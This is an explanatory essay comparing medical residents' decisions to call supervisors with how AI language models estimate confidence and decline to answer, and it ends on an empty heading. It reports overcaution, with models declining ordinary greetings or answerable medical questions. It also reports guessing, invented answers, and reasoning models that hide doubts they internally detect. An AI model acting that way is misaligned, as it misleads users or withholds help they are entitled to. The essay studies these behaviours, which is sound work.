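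Confidence sometimes responds more to difficulty than it did in Meyer's study. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (2025), physiotherapists assessed three virtual patients with back pain. On the easy case, 94.5% chose the same diagnosis, and confidence averaged 75.7 out of 100. On the difficult case, only 41.7% chose the most common diagnosis, cancer that had spread to the spine, and average confidence fell to 62.6. However, confidence was no lower than on the medium case (61.9), and 18.1% of the physiotherapists attributed the difficult patient's pain to ordinary, nonspecific back trouble.

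### Slowing down

In work published from 2007 onwards, Carol-anne Moulton and colleagues described good self-monitoring in the operating theatre. Experienced surgeons do much of a routine operation with little conscious effort. The researchers found that these surgeons paid more attention when something unusual or complicated came up, and so avoided potential errors. The researchers called this "slowing down". For example, a surgeon removing a gallbladder might be chatting to the team until a duct turns up in an unexpected place, then fall silent, check the anatomy again, and perhaps ask a colleague to look.

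The surgeon in this example only needs to notice that the case no longer looks like the usual one, without knowing what is wrong. That is easier than recognising that a finished diagnosis is mistaken. The research shows that experienced surgeons do slow down, but it doesn't report how often they fail to. They can also compare the current operation with hundreds of ordinary ones. A junior who still finds every operation effortful has no such routine for comparison, and may not be able to tell dangerous anatomy from unfamiliar anatomy.

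Fatigue probably makes slowing down less reliable. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* (2026), a review, links up to a third of surgical errors to excessive workload and fatigue, and reports that clinical judgement can decline after about four hours of operating. *Decision Fatigue in the Attending Surgeon* (2026) argues that fatigue most impairs decisions that require abstract reasoning and combine several sources of information. Judging that an operation is no longer routine is often such a decision. Neither article measures whether tired surgeons notice fewer of their own errors. If they do, residents will be worst at judging when to call for help late in a night shift, when the supervisor is at home.

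### Which judgements a supervisor can use

Supervisors have more reason to rely on a trainee's self-monitoring than on the trainee's self-assessment. To judge whether a resident can work alone, they should therefore look at what the resident did when cases became difficult and give little weight to the resident's self-ratings.

To choose which patients to ask for help with, a resident needs what psychologists call resolution, which means being more confident when right than when wrong. Calibration is the wrong test of this ability, because a resident who is 90% sure about every patient, and right about 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones to call about. Fraundorf and colleagues think doctors also need calibration, to judge whether they know enough about a subject at all, and note that hardly anyone has compared the value of the two.

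Good self-monitoring in one area is also weak evidence of it in another. In the Canadian examination, candidates who were good at flagging their errors were not reliably the ones who changed wrong answers or slowed down on them. The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. High performers most likely monitored themselves better because they knew more medicine, and so had more to check their answers against. This is a good reason to grant independence task by task, since a resident who knows exactly when to call about chest pain may not know when to call about a psychotic patient.

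Even in a familiar area, people can make errors without any sign that they are wrong. Fraundorf and colleagues explain that people can't inspect the quality of their own knowledge directly, and judge it partly by how easily an answer comes to mind. This usually works, because the right diagnosis often comes quickly to a doctor, but a wrong diagnosis that comes just as quickly feels the same. On some very difficult questions, where most people give the same wrong answer, the more confident answers are less likely to be right. Doctors may also never find out about such errors, since the patient may recover anyway, go to another hospital or die. Telling people about these biases is not always enough to remove them.

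A resident who is wrong but has no doubts won't call for help, however humble they are, so fixed rules about when to call are most useful in these cases. Even people with low confidence sometimes fail to seek help, partly for social reasons.

New residents often have several of these problems at once. They know less, so they have less to check their judgements against, and they have seen too few ordinary cases to recognise an odd one. They can improve if they find out where they were wrong. When Agrawal and colleagues let their students review the test, the students spent 8.3 seconds on each item they had got wrong and 4.0 seconds on each item they had got right. They paid particular attention to items they had mistakenly chosen to attempt or defer. Residents can learn from their cases in the same way only if someone tells them which of their confident decisions were wrong.

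## How AI systems estimate their own errors and decline to answer

A medical resident deciding whether to call a supervisor has only a sense of doubt to rely on, which nobody else can inspect. Engineers can get a confidence score from many AI systems and set a threshold in advance, below which the system declines to answer or a human takes over. This works only if the score tends to be lower when the system is wrong.

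Most of the research is on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best models now give far fewer wrong answers to obscure questions than the best models did a year ago, partly because they decline to answer more often. Other models still answer almost every question.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. In an example from *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a user asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Berlin". The probability reflects which words usually follow such a prompt in the training text, so it can also be high for a popular misconception. It also depends on wording, so a model that is equally likely to write "Paris" or "The capital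 is Paris" gives each a middling probability, even though both are the same answer.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the answer is a single letter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on these questions after pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good responses. Moon (2026) measured a similar change in four families of small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Training on preferred responses raised their overconfidence by 9.3 percentage points and left accuracy almost unchanged. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so a simple rescaling could correct most of the overconfidence.

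Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer, as a percentage. These figures tend to be too high, and in Moon's models they bunched near the top of the scale. Moon tried training OLMo 3 7B to state better-calibrated figures. Two of the three trained versions gave 29% for about 99% of their answers. This brought their average confidence closer to their actual accuracy, but a figure that hardly varies is useless for choosing which questions to answer. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers can also show a model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of the "yes" option, a measure called P(True).

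In repeated sampling, researchers ask a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and measure how much they vary, for example with semantic entropy. Wide variation suggests that the model may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, and their variation would have shown that it was guessing. But agreement among samples can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time, although the right answer is 1.

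The remaining approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on this activity to predict whether the model's answer will be right, or whether the question has an answer at all. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tested one internal signal in ten open models, and for some unanswerable questions the signal still pointed towards answering. A mechanism that Anthropic found in one of its models suggests how this can happen. A circuit that produces "I don't know" was on by default, and a familiar name switched it off (Naru News, 2026, *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?*). When a name was familiar but the model couldn't answer the question about that person, the model made up an answer. Doctors make a similar mistake when they trust a diagnosis because it came to mind easily.

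### Coverage, error and calibration

Suppose a system faces 100 questions, answers the 60 it is surest of, and gets 3 wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60%. Its error rate on those answers is 3 in 60, or 5%. By the same measures, trainee B had 83% coverage and 2.4% error, and trainee A, who never called, had 100% coverage and 5% error.

Lowering the confidence cut-off raises coverage and usually the error rate too. To compare two systems fairly, researchers therefore set them to the same coverage and see which makes fewer errors.

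Calibration error measures how far a system's confidence is from its actual accuracy. Suppose the system's confidence was 90% for each of the 60 questions it answered and 70% for each of the other 40. It got 57 of the 60 right, or 95%. If it had answered the other 40, it would have got 20 right, or 50%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the questions, which is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 points.

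Changing the two labels to 95% and 50% would eliminate the calibration error, but the system would still answer the same 60 questions. Calibration matters for choosing the cut-off.

In 1970, C. K. Chow derived the confidence threshold above which a machine should classify a case rather than reject it. Let an error carry a loss E and a rejection a loss R. If the machine's answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected loss of (1 − p)E, which is lower than the loss from rejecting when p is greater than 1 − R/E. If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, the machine should answer only when p is above 90%. Later researchers built the field of selective prediction on this idea, studying what share of cases a system must decline to reach a given error rate. Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities. A system that is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence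 will answer many cases it should have rejected.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the exams that developers use to compare language models. They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average. This is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t.

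At a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Confidence | Expected score from answering, t = 0.75 | Expected score under ordinary grading | Score from abstaining, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Ordinary grading gives no points for either a wrong answer or a blank, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than leaving the question blank. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 right. Under ordinary grading, the model that guesses scores 76 and the one that abstains scores 70. If each error lost 3 points, the guessing model's 24 errors would reduce its score to 4, while the other would still score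 70.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer judged fair despite containing invented facts. They argue that adding a few tests for invented facts won't help much as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

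"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains that models often have to guess because some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The arithmetic of the scoring argument is correct, but it is less certain how much of models' guessing comes from developers optimizing for benchmark scores. Developers also train models on human preferences, and people may prefer a confident answer.

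### Whether models follow a stated threshold

If grading is the problem, stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions should help. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models in a 2026 version of their work, which Moon describes. The models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

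Moon ran a more detailed test on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold.

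Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they didn't need to estimate it, but their choices still barely followed the threshold. When abstention rose to 91%, the model had mostly learned that "I abstain" was an acceptable reply, though a developer might mistake the rise for caution about its own errors.

Engineers can instead use ordinary code to decide whether a model should answer. Moon recorded each answer with its P(True) score, used questions with known answers to convert the scores into realistic probabilities, and had the code withhold answers whose probability fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 0.75 they answered 17%, with 82% right, and at 0.9 only 4%, with 89% right. Under this method, known as Chow's rule, raising the threshold can't increase the share of questions answered.

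The conversion needs enough data of the right kind, though. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, when the scores were converted using 100 known answers, the system did worse than if it had never answered, while 200 were enough to make answering worthwhile. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and applied it to another (PopQA) at the same threshold, the models again did worse than if they had never answered, so, like residents, they needed to be checked separately for each kind of question.

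Training a model to apply the threshold also gave fragile results. After one such attempt, OLMo 3 answered 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. These results come from small models answering short factual questions, and larger models may do better. But a hospital that tested a system's caution with one prompt would have reason to test it again after any change to the prompt's wording.

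### Questions that have no answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, notes that even the most capable model can't be right about everything, because some questions have no answer. A user may ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating its weight. A system should ask for the weight or explain what is missing.

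*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models abstain from answering when they should. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions, including questions with missing information, false premises, answers nobody knows, and answers that had changed since the model's training. The researchers also took maths and science problems and deleted the background needed to solve them. A model could abstain by refusing to answer, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. A smaller language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and was right about 88% of the time on a sample that people had labelled.

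The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. When models abstained, they were usually right to, so the common failure in 2025 was answering questions they should have declined.

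Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built on. Abstention fell by 24% on average, including in maths and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. When a problem lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

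Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of the open model Tülu 3 saved at successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages, then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check as correct. This second comparison roughly fits the argument that scoring encourages guessing, but the drop could have a simpler cause, since such training contains few problems whose right answer is "this can't be solved".

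The reasoning models had often detected the difficulty. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not report it. Whether a model reports its doubts truthfully depends on honesty as well as ability. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them decline many more answerable questions.

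A single confidence threshold can miss unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes the chance that an answer is wrong from the chance that the question has no answer, and finds that estimating them requires different signals. A model could assign high confidence to a standard dose for the dog, and all its samples could agree, even though the dog's weight is missing. This is a reason for medical systems to check separately whether they have the necessary information.

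### What current models do

AbstentionBench covers models from 2024 and early 2025. For newer ones, the best regular measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's set of 6,000 hard factual questions in six fields, including health and law. Models get no search tools and are told that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

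In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on this version with 54, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The published scores are enough to calculate coverage and error for some models, if partly right answers count as declined.

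| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Coverage | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 88% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 67% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 63% | 7% |

Much of the improvement since 2025 comes from higher accuracy. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, but it still answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, on about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Carbon gets fewer right but is wrong far less often. With no penalty for errors, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. At a threshold of 0.75, which deducts 3 points for each error, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. This comparison is slightly unfair to Fable, which might abstain more if its instructions stated the penalty. Still, Carbon's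 pattern of answers is clearly better for a system that renews prescriptions.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that accuracy on these questions rises with model size, but that the tendency to answer wrongly instead of abstaining doesn't track size. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different companies led in different fields, so one overall score isn't enough to choose a model for a clinic or a law firm.

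Most medical tests of abstention itself have used smaller models, and the results are discouraging. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-14B, which got 47.8% of medical questions right when it had to answer. Given the option to abstain, it declined 22.2% of them, and its accuracy fell to 37.2% with abstentions counted as wrong. Accuracy would have fallen by as much if the model had declined the same number of questions at random. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the model declined only 1.3% of questions.

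Artificial Analysis runs a version of the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark that gives AI systems 120 legal tasks and awards no credit for work containing a material fabrication. This is stricter than ordinary grading, but a system that submits nothing presumably gets no credit either, so by the argument of Kalai and colleagues, it still loses nothing by guessing.

### Declining too often

A system that answers nothing makes no errors but is useless. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful program, which uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and returns "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents a fact, but few people would want it as an assistant.

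Some popular measures reward declining to answer. Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by all the questions it didn't get right. The earlier Gemini 3 Flash reached 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, and Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, 4%. That may be a huge advance, but a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier edition of its table, Artificial Analysis ranked a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1%. Buyers need to consider the rate together with how many questions the model answers correctly.

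Making a model more cautious can also make it decline requests that need no caution. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that strengthened an internal signal for abstaining. As intended, the models then declined far more of the questions that had no good answer. But they also declined between 64% and 90% of ordinary conversational openers, compared with 8% to 14% before the change. A Llama model that had previously given a normal answer to "Hey man, what's up?" now replied that there was no prior conversation or context.

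Declining to answer a question that has a correct answer is more serious in medicine. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on medical exam questions that included "I don't know" as an option. When asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates, the model chose "I don't know" because it lacked context, and the paper presents this as a success. But the question had a correct answer, which a nurse would need to decide whether a vaccine is still usable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) cites earlier work showing that encouraging models to abstain generally makes the answers they do give more accurate, but they get fewer questions right in total.

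The objection supports counting needless abstentions, but it is a poor reason to let a system guess. Carbon declined or only partly answered 37 questions in 100. If nobody picks up those cases, 37 people go without a full answer. If a supervisor does, the supervisor gets 37 calls, compared with 17 from trainee B. The benchmark's questions are deliberately obscure, so a system doing routine work should need to decline fewer.

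## Why trainees who need help do not always ask

Residents decide for themselves when to call a supervisor, whereas developers can set an AI system's threshold for asking for help. Residents consider how the call will look, because the senior doctor who could help is often the one who grades them and decides how much independence they get next. A resident who is unsure about a patient at night therefore has a reason not to call that has nothing to do with the patient.

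### Asking the person who grades you

Kennedy and colleagues studied both what supervisors look for and when trainees ask for help in their fieldwork in Canadian teaching hospitals. *Preserving Professional Credibility*, published in the British Medical Journal in 2009, draws on observation of and interviews with 124 people, including 57 residents and 28 medical students. Whether trainees asked for support depended on the clinical question (its importance and whether it fell within their scope), on how available and approachable the supervisor was, and on their own skill, desire for independence and concern about evaluation.

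Trainees believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, threatened their credibility, so they built a case for why the question mattered, saved questions for a good moment, made a plan first, and chose carefully whom to ask. Making a plan first is harmless, and supervisors like it. Saving questions is riskier, because a question about a patient's falling blood pressure at two in the morning is much less useful if it waits until the morning round.

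Grading is only part of the pressure. Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently*, traced it partly to heavy workloads and constant evaluation, and partly to trainees' wish to be seen as real doctors, whom they pictured as autonomous high achievers. A programme that stopped grading residents would still have the last problem. (Both papers rest on the same fieldwork as the team's 2008 study, so the three together are less evidence than they appear.)

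A Dutch study found much the same a decade later. For *An act of performance*, Jansen, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 residents in Amsterdam, half in their first two years and half in their fifth or sixth. The interviewer began by talking about "checking" and "consulting" instead of "help-seeking", because residents were very wary of that term or insisted that they never asked for help.

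The residents treated asking for help as a performance that could affect their assessment. They described safe patient care as non-negotiable, but they weighed it against showing that they could work independently, keeping their credibility and being accepted by the team. One senior resident said that a reputation for indecisiveness "will stick to you". They found the decision hardest when the problem was small, such as a slightly abnormal laboratory result.

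Residents rehearsed many questions with colleagues before taking them to the supervisor. Junior residents in particular would show an ECG to a nurse or a fellow resident and ask whether it looked abnormal, or whether they should consult the supervisor. Jansen and colleagues compare this to the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between what people do backstage and what they show an audience. A rehearsal can help the patient, since an experienced nurse may spot the problem and insist that the resident call the supervisor. It can also keep the resident from making a necessary call, if a colleague who knows no more than the resident says that the ECG is fine.

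Researchers at the University of Chicago interviewed 42 internal medicine residents in 2006, each within a week of their last night on call. The residents said they turned first to colleagues and the literature, then to senior residents, then to specialty fellows, and to the attending last. They held back from calling the attending because they feared losing autonomy, exposing gaps in their knowledge and "being a bother". They did so even though a new rule required them to contact the attending at least once a night about new admissions.

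Residents recalled 18 incidents in which they had been unsure what to do. In at least 10 of these, patients came to harm or waited longer for a test or procedure they needed, and two patients had cardiac arrests and died. The residents chose the incidents from memory, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often uncertainty leads to harm, and an earlier call might not have changed every outcome. Residents were sometimes unsure whether they could do a procedure at all, which a phone call doesn't fix.

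### When a call seems worth it

In the choice these residents describe, let p be the resident's estimate of the probability that a call would prevent a harm of size H. Let t be the value of the supervisor's time and s the social penalty to the resident for calling. If only the patient and the supervisor count, the call is worth making when pH is greater than t, that is, when p is above t/H. A resident who also counts the social penalty will call only when p is above (t + s)/H.

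Suppose H is 100, t is 2 and s is 8. The resident should call whenever there is more than a 2% chance that calling would prevent the harm, but will call only when the chance is above 10%. (This is Chow's rule again, with embarrassment added to the penalty for declining.) At 40%, the resident calls with or without the embarrassment. Between 2% and 10%, the resident doesn't call, and any one case would probably have turned out fine anyway. But 100 such cases at 5% each would include about five harms that a call would have prevented.

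This fits the finding that Amsterdam residents struggled most with small problems. It also fits the work of Wiese and colleagues. They report that supervisors discourage calls by being intolerant, mentioning how busy they are or complaining about earlier calls, but suggest that this may matter only when the need for help isn't clear-cut. The comparison omits that residents also suffer when a patient is harmed, which pushes them towards calling, and that a well-judged call can improve their standing.

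In the best numerical test so far, trainees who had concerns about getting help in front of patients did not seek it significantly less often. Sturman, Tapley and colleagues, in *Utilisation of in-consultation supervisor assistance in general practice training*, had Australian trainee GPs record whether they sought a supervisor's help during each of 60 consecutive consultations. In an earlier survey, 19% of trainees had said that patients thought less of their competence after they got help, and 55% had said they were more comfortable presenting the problem out of the patient's hearing. Across 47,915 consultations, the odds of seeking help were 1.09 times as high among trainees who believed that patients thought less of them as among other trainees (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.31), and 0.90 times as high among those who preferred to be out of earshot (0.77 to 1.05).

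This counts against a simple version of the cost-benefit account, but only weakly against the version that matters here, in which trainees fear their supervisors' judgment. Patients don't grade trainees, and the study didn't measure what trainees feared their supervisors would think. The supervisors were also unusually welcoming, since 97% of trainees said theirs encouraged them to ask. Trainees who ask often also have more chances to notice a patient's doubtful look, which could hide any deterrent effect of those looks.

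### What a supervisor can learn from silence

When residents don't call for help they need, patients go without it and supervisors lose information. Suppose that after a year, trainee B's calls have fallen from 170 to 85 per 1,000 cases. B may have learned more medicine, or may be calling less because a supervisor snapped at B for calling.

| | B at the start | B has learned more | B is afraid to call |
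|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong if working alone | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Calls | 170 | 85 | 85 |
| Calls that corrected an error | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that reach patients | 20 | 10 | 60 |

The supervisor sees only the two middle rows, which are the same for the better B and the frightened B. But six times as many errors reach patients with the frightened B, more than the 50 with trainee A, who never calls. A supervisor who takes fewer calls as a sign of progress could give both versions of B more independence.

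Trainees ask for help less often as they advance. Sturman and colleagues found that trainees sought help in 14.5% of consultations in their first six-month term and 5.6% in their third. Most of that drop is presumably due to learning, but the senior residents in Amsterdam also felt more pressure to manage without help, and the rate alone can't show how much of the drop is due to each.

A supervisor could find out by looking into some of the cases the resident handled without calling, but residents may take questions about them badly. In *An Offer You Can't Refuse*, van der Ven, Wijnands and colleagues (2026) observed 43 conversations between residents and supervisors in a Dutch geriatric department and interviewed ten residents and nine supervisors. Residents tended to read a series of questions as a sign of limited trust, and one said the conversation "turns into a kind of exam". Supervisors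 could show trust by not asking about a task, which left the resident responsible for its quality. In a later group discussion, some supervisors were surprised that extensive questioning could make residents feel unsafe.

The residents said they would be more at ease if they knew that the questions were meant to teach. A supervisor can easily say this, though it won't always be true. The study covered one department and mainly examined how residents learn to work with other specialties, so its findings on trust are somewhat incidental.

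Too much trust can also keep residents from asking for help. Gin, Tsoi and colleagues (2021), in *How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care*, asked 21 paediatric residents in San Francisco to recall first-year cases in which their supervising senior resident had trusted them too little, too much or about right. Residents who felt under-trusted described being micromanaged and losing confidence. Those who felt over-trusted described tasks beyond their ability, unavailable supervisors, and barriers to asking for or getting help. One felt "a little alone and vulnerable". Some turned to nurses, other residents or attendings instead, so the supervisor who had overestimated them might never have heard about the problem and might have taken the lack of calls as a sign that the trust was deserved.

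### Rules that require a call

Trainees sometimes do not call because they think a call is unnecessary, rather than because they fear looking weak. *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) followed up 80 critical events of predefined types and found that residents had not told the attending surgeon about 26 of them. Residents said that every attending they did contact was receptive, but in 61 of the 80 events they thought that safe care did not require contact. The paper concludes that the failures came more from residents' view of what was necessary than from unwelcoming seniors.

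The residents' view of what was necessary was often wrong, or at least different from the surgeons'. The attending changed the patient's management in 18 of the 54 events they did discuss. If the same proportion held for the other 26, about nine patients missed a change of plan. The true number is probably lower, because residents are more likely to report the more serious events.

The finding may be more compatible with the social explanation than it looks. In the comparison above, a resident stays silent either because p seems low or because s is high, and can easily say "it wasn't necessary" in both cases. Caprice Greenberg, one of the researchers, allowed for both when she said that residents "either felt unempowered to call or they felt that it wasn't necessary".

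CRICO's *July Safety Salute* describes how the chiefs of surgery at the Harvard hospitals found that residents delayed calls or decided against them, and drew up a "trigger card" of events that should prompt a call. MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication* lists many of these events, including transfer into or out of intensive care, cardiac arrest, a new arrhythmia, an unplanned transfusion, and a medication error that needed treatment. Residents had to call at any hour. After the change, they failed to report 1 of 47 critical events, or 2%, compared with 33% before.

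A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study compared results before and after the policy, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. It also measured whether residents reported events, not whether fewer patients were harmed. CRICO's *A Policy-Based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns* (2011) accordingly credits the policy with reducing "potentially harmful" breakdowns in communication.

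A list should work whichever explanation is right. The resident doesn't have to estimate p, since the rule settles whether to call. Calling also does little to harm the resident's standing with the supervisor, because everyone has to make the same call. Some British maternity units go further and require the consultant to come in. *Consultant presence in the maternity unit* (Buchanan, 2026), a guideline for NHS Lanarkshire in Scotland, lists emergencies that the consultant should attend in person "whatever the level of the trainee", such as eclampsia (seizures in pregnancy or soon after birth) and maternal collapse. An experienced trainee therefore doesn't look less capable because the consultant is there. Developers of AI agents use fixed approval points in a similar way.

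Lists are weakest in unclear cases that nobody thought to write down, which is also where trainees' worry about being judged for asking matters most. To cover these cases, the Harvard triggers include a trainee's own concern, or a nurse's request to call the attending. The guideline of Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust in England likewise requires doctors at every level to call for help if they feel they need a consultant, "even outside the list". The clause about a nurse's request is the most useful of these, because it doesn't depend on the resident noticing the problem or being willing to call.

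### Making it easier to call

For unlisted cases, supervisors can try to make asking easier. Wiese and colleagues found that trainees are encouraged to call when supervisors communicate clearly about when to do it, and the Amsterdam residents said the same about supervisors who explained what they expected. But such conversations were very rare, so residents asked nurses and each other what a given supervisor wanted. A supervisor could say at the start of a shift, "Call me if anyone needs more oxygen, if a family is unhappy, or if you've been wondering for ten minutes whether to call me." The last item makes doubt itself a reason to call. None of these studies tested a particular wording.

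Written policy can also put a duty on the person receiving the call. Under NHS Scotland's *Indications for obstetric consultant attendance in labour ward*, staff should not hesitate to call consultants, and consultants should respond positively. American programmes must provide a psychologically safe environment, which ACGME defines as one where people feel able to ask for help and admit mistakes without fear of humiliation. A hospital can check whether a resident reported a cardiac arrest much more easily than whether a consultant sounded impatient on the phone.

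Seniors can also call the trainees. Physician's Weekly describes a policy that required fellows to phone the residents in a surgical intensive care unit at least once a night, combined with a seminar on acceptable ways to reach senior surgeons. Communication of events improved by 10%. The gain is modest, the programme is only briefly reported, and it is unclear whether the calls or the seminar helped. The idea of calling still makes sense, because a resident who is already on the phone can mention a worry without having to decide that it justifies waking someone.

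Supervisors might also involve trainees when they ask for help themselves. *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently* suggests this as a way to weaken the ideal of the doctor who never needs help. For example, an attending might phone a cardiologist in front of the resident and say, "I'm not sure what I'm looking at." This is the only one of these remedies aimed at what trainees think a good doctor is like, but it is also the least proven, because the paper derives it from theories of learning and leaves testing it to others.

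### The Bawa-Garba case

A British case shows what can happen when a trainee tells a senior about a problem but the senior doesn't take over. On 18 February 2011 Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a paediatrician in her sixth year of specialist training and recently back from maternity leave, was in charge of his care that day and at first suspected gastroenteritis. The consultant on call was away from the hospital until the afternoon, and a computer failure delayed the blood results.

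At the afternoon handover, Bawa-Garba told the consultant about Jack's abnormal results. He did not examine Jack, and she did not ask him to. Her defence argued that she had flagged the results and he had overlooked their significance. He said he would have expected her to stress them. She had given him the information, but neither of them had made clear who would decide about Jack's care. The NHS Scotland guideline addresses this by requiring staff to make requests clearly, in a structured form, and to document them.

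In 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter, and she received a suspended prison sentence. In 2017 a medical tribunal suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council appealed, and in January 2018 the High Court ordered her struck off. In August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension, holding in *Bawa-Garba v General Medical Council* that the tribunal could, without contradicting the jury, consider the failings of other staff and the hospital when choosing a sanction.

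British trainees have to keep written reflections on their work, including their mistakes, and doctors widely believed that the prosecution had used Bawa-Garba's reflections against her. The Medical Protection Society, which supported her defence, said that her electronic training portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. The belief spread anyway, and some doctors talked of leaving their reflections blank or writing nothing important in them.

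Their fear had some basis in law, since courts can order doctors to hand over such notes. Sir Norman Williams's review for the government, *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018), recommended removing the General Medical Council's power to demand reflective material when it investigates a doctor. The GMC said it did not ask for such notes in its investigations. Neither the recommendation nor the GMC's statement limited the power of the courts, so trainees who write down what they failed to notice still can't be certain who will read it.

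## How AI agents decide whether to act, ask or hand over

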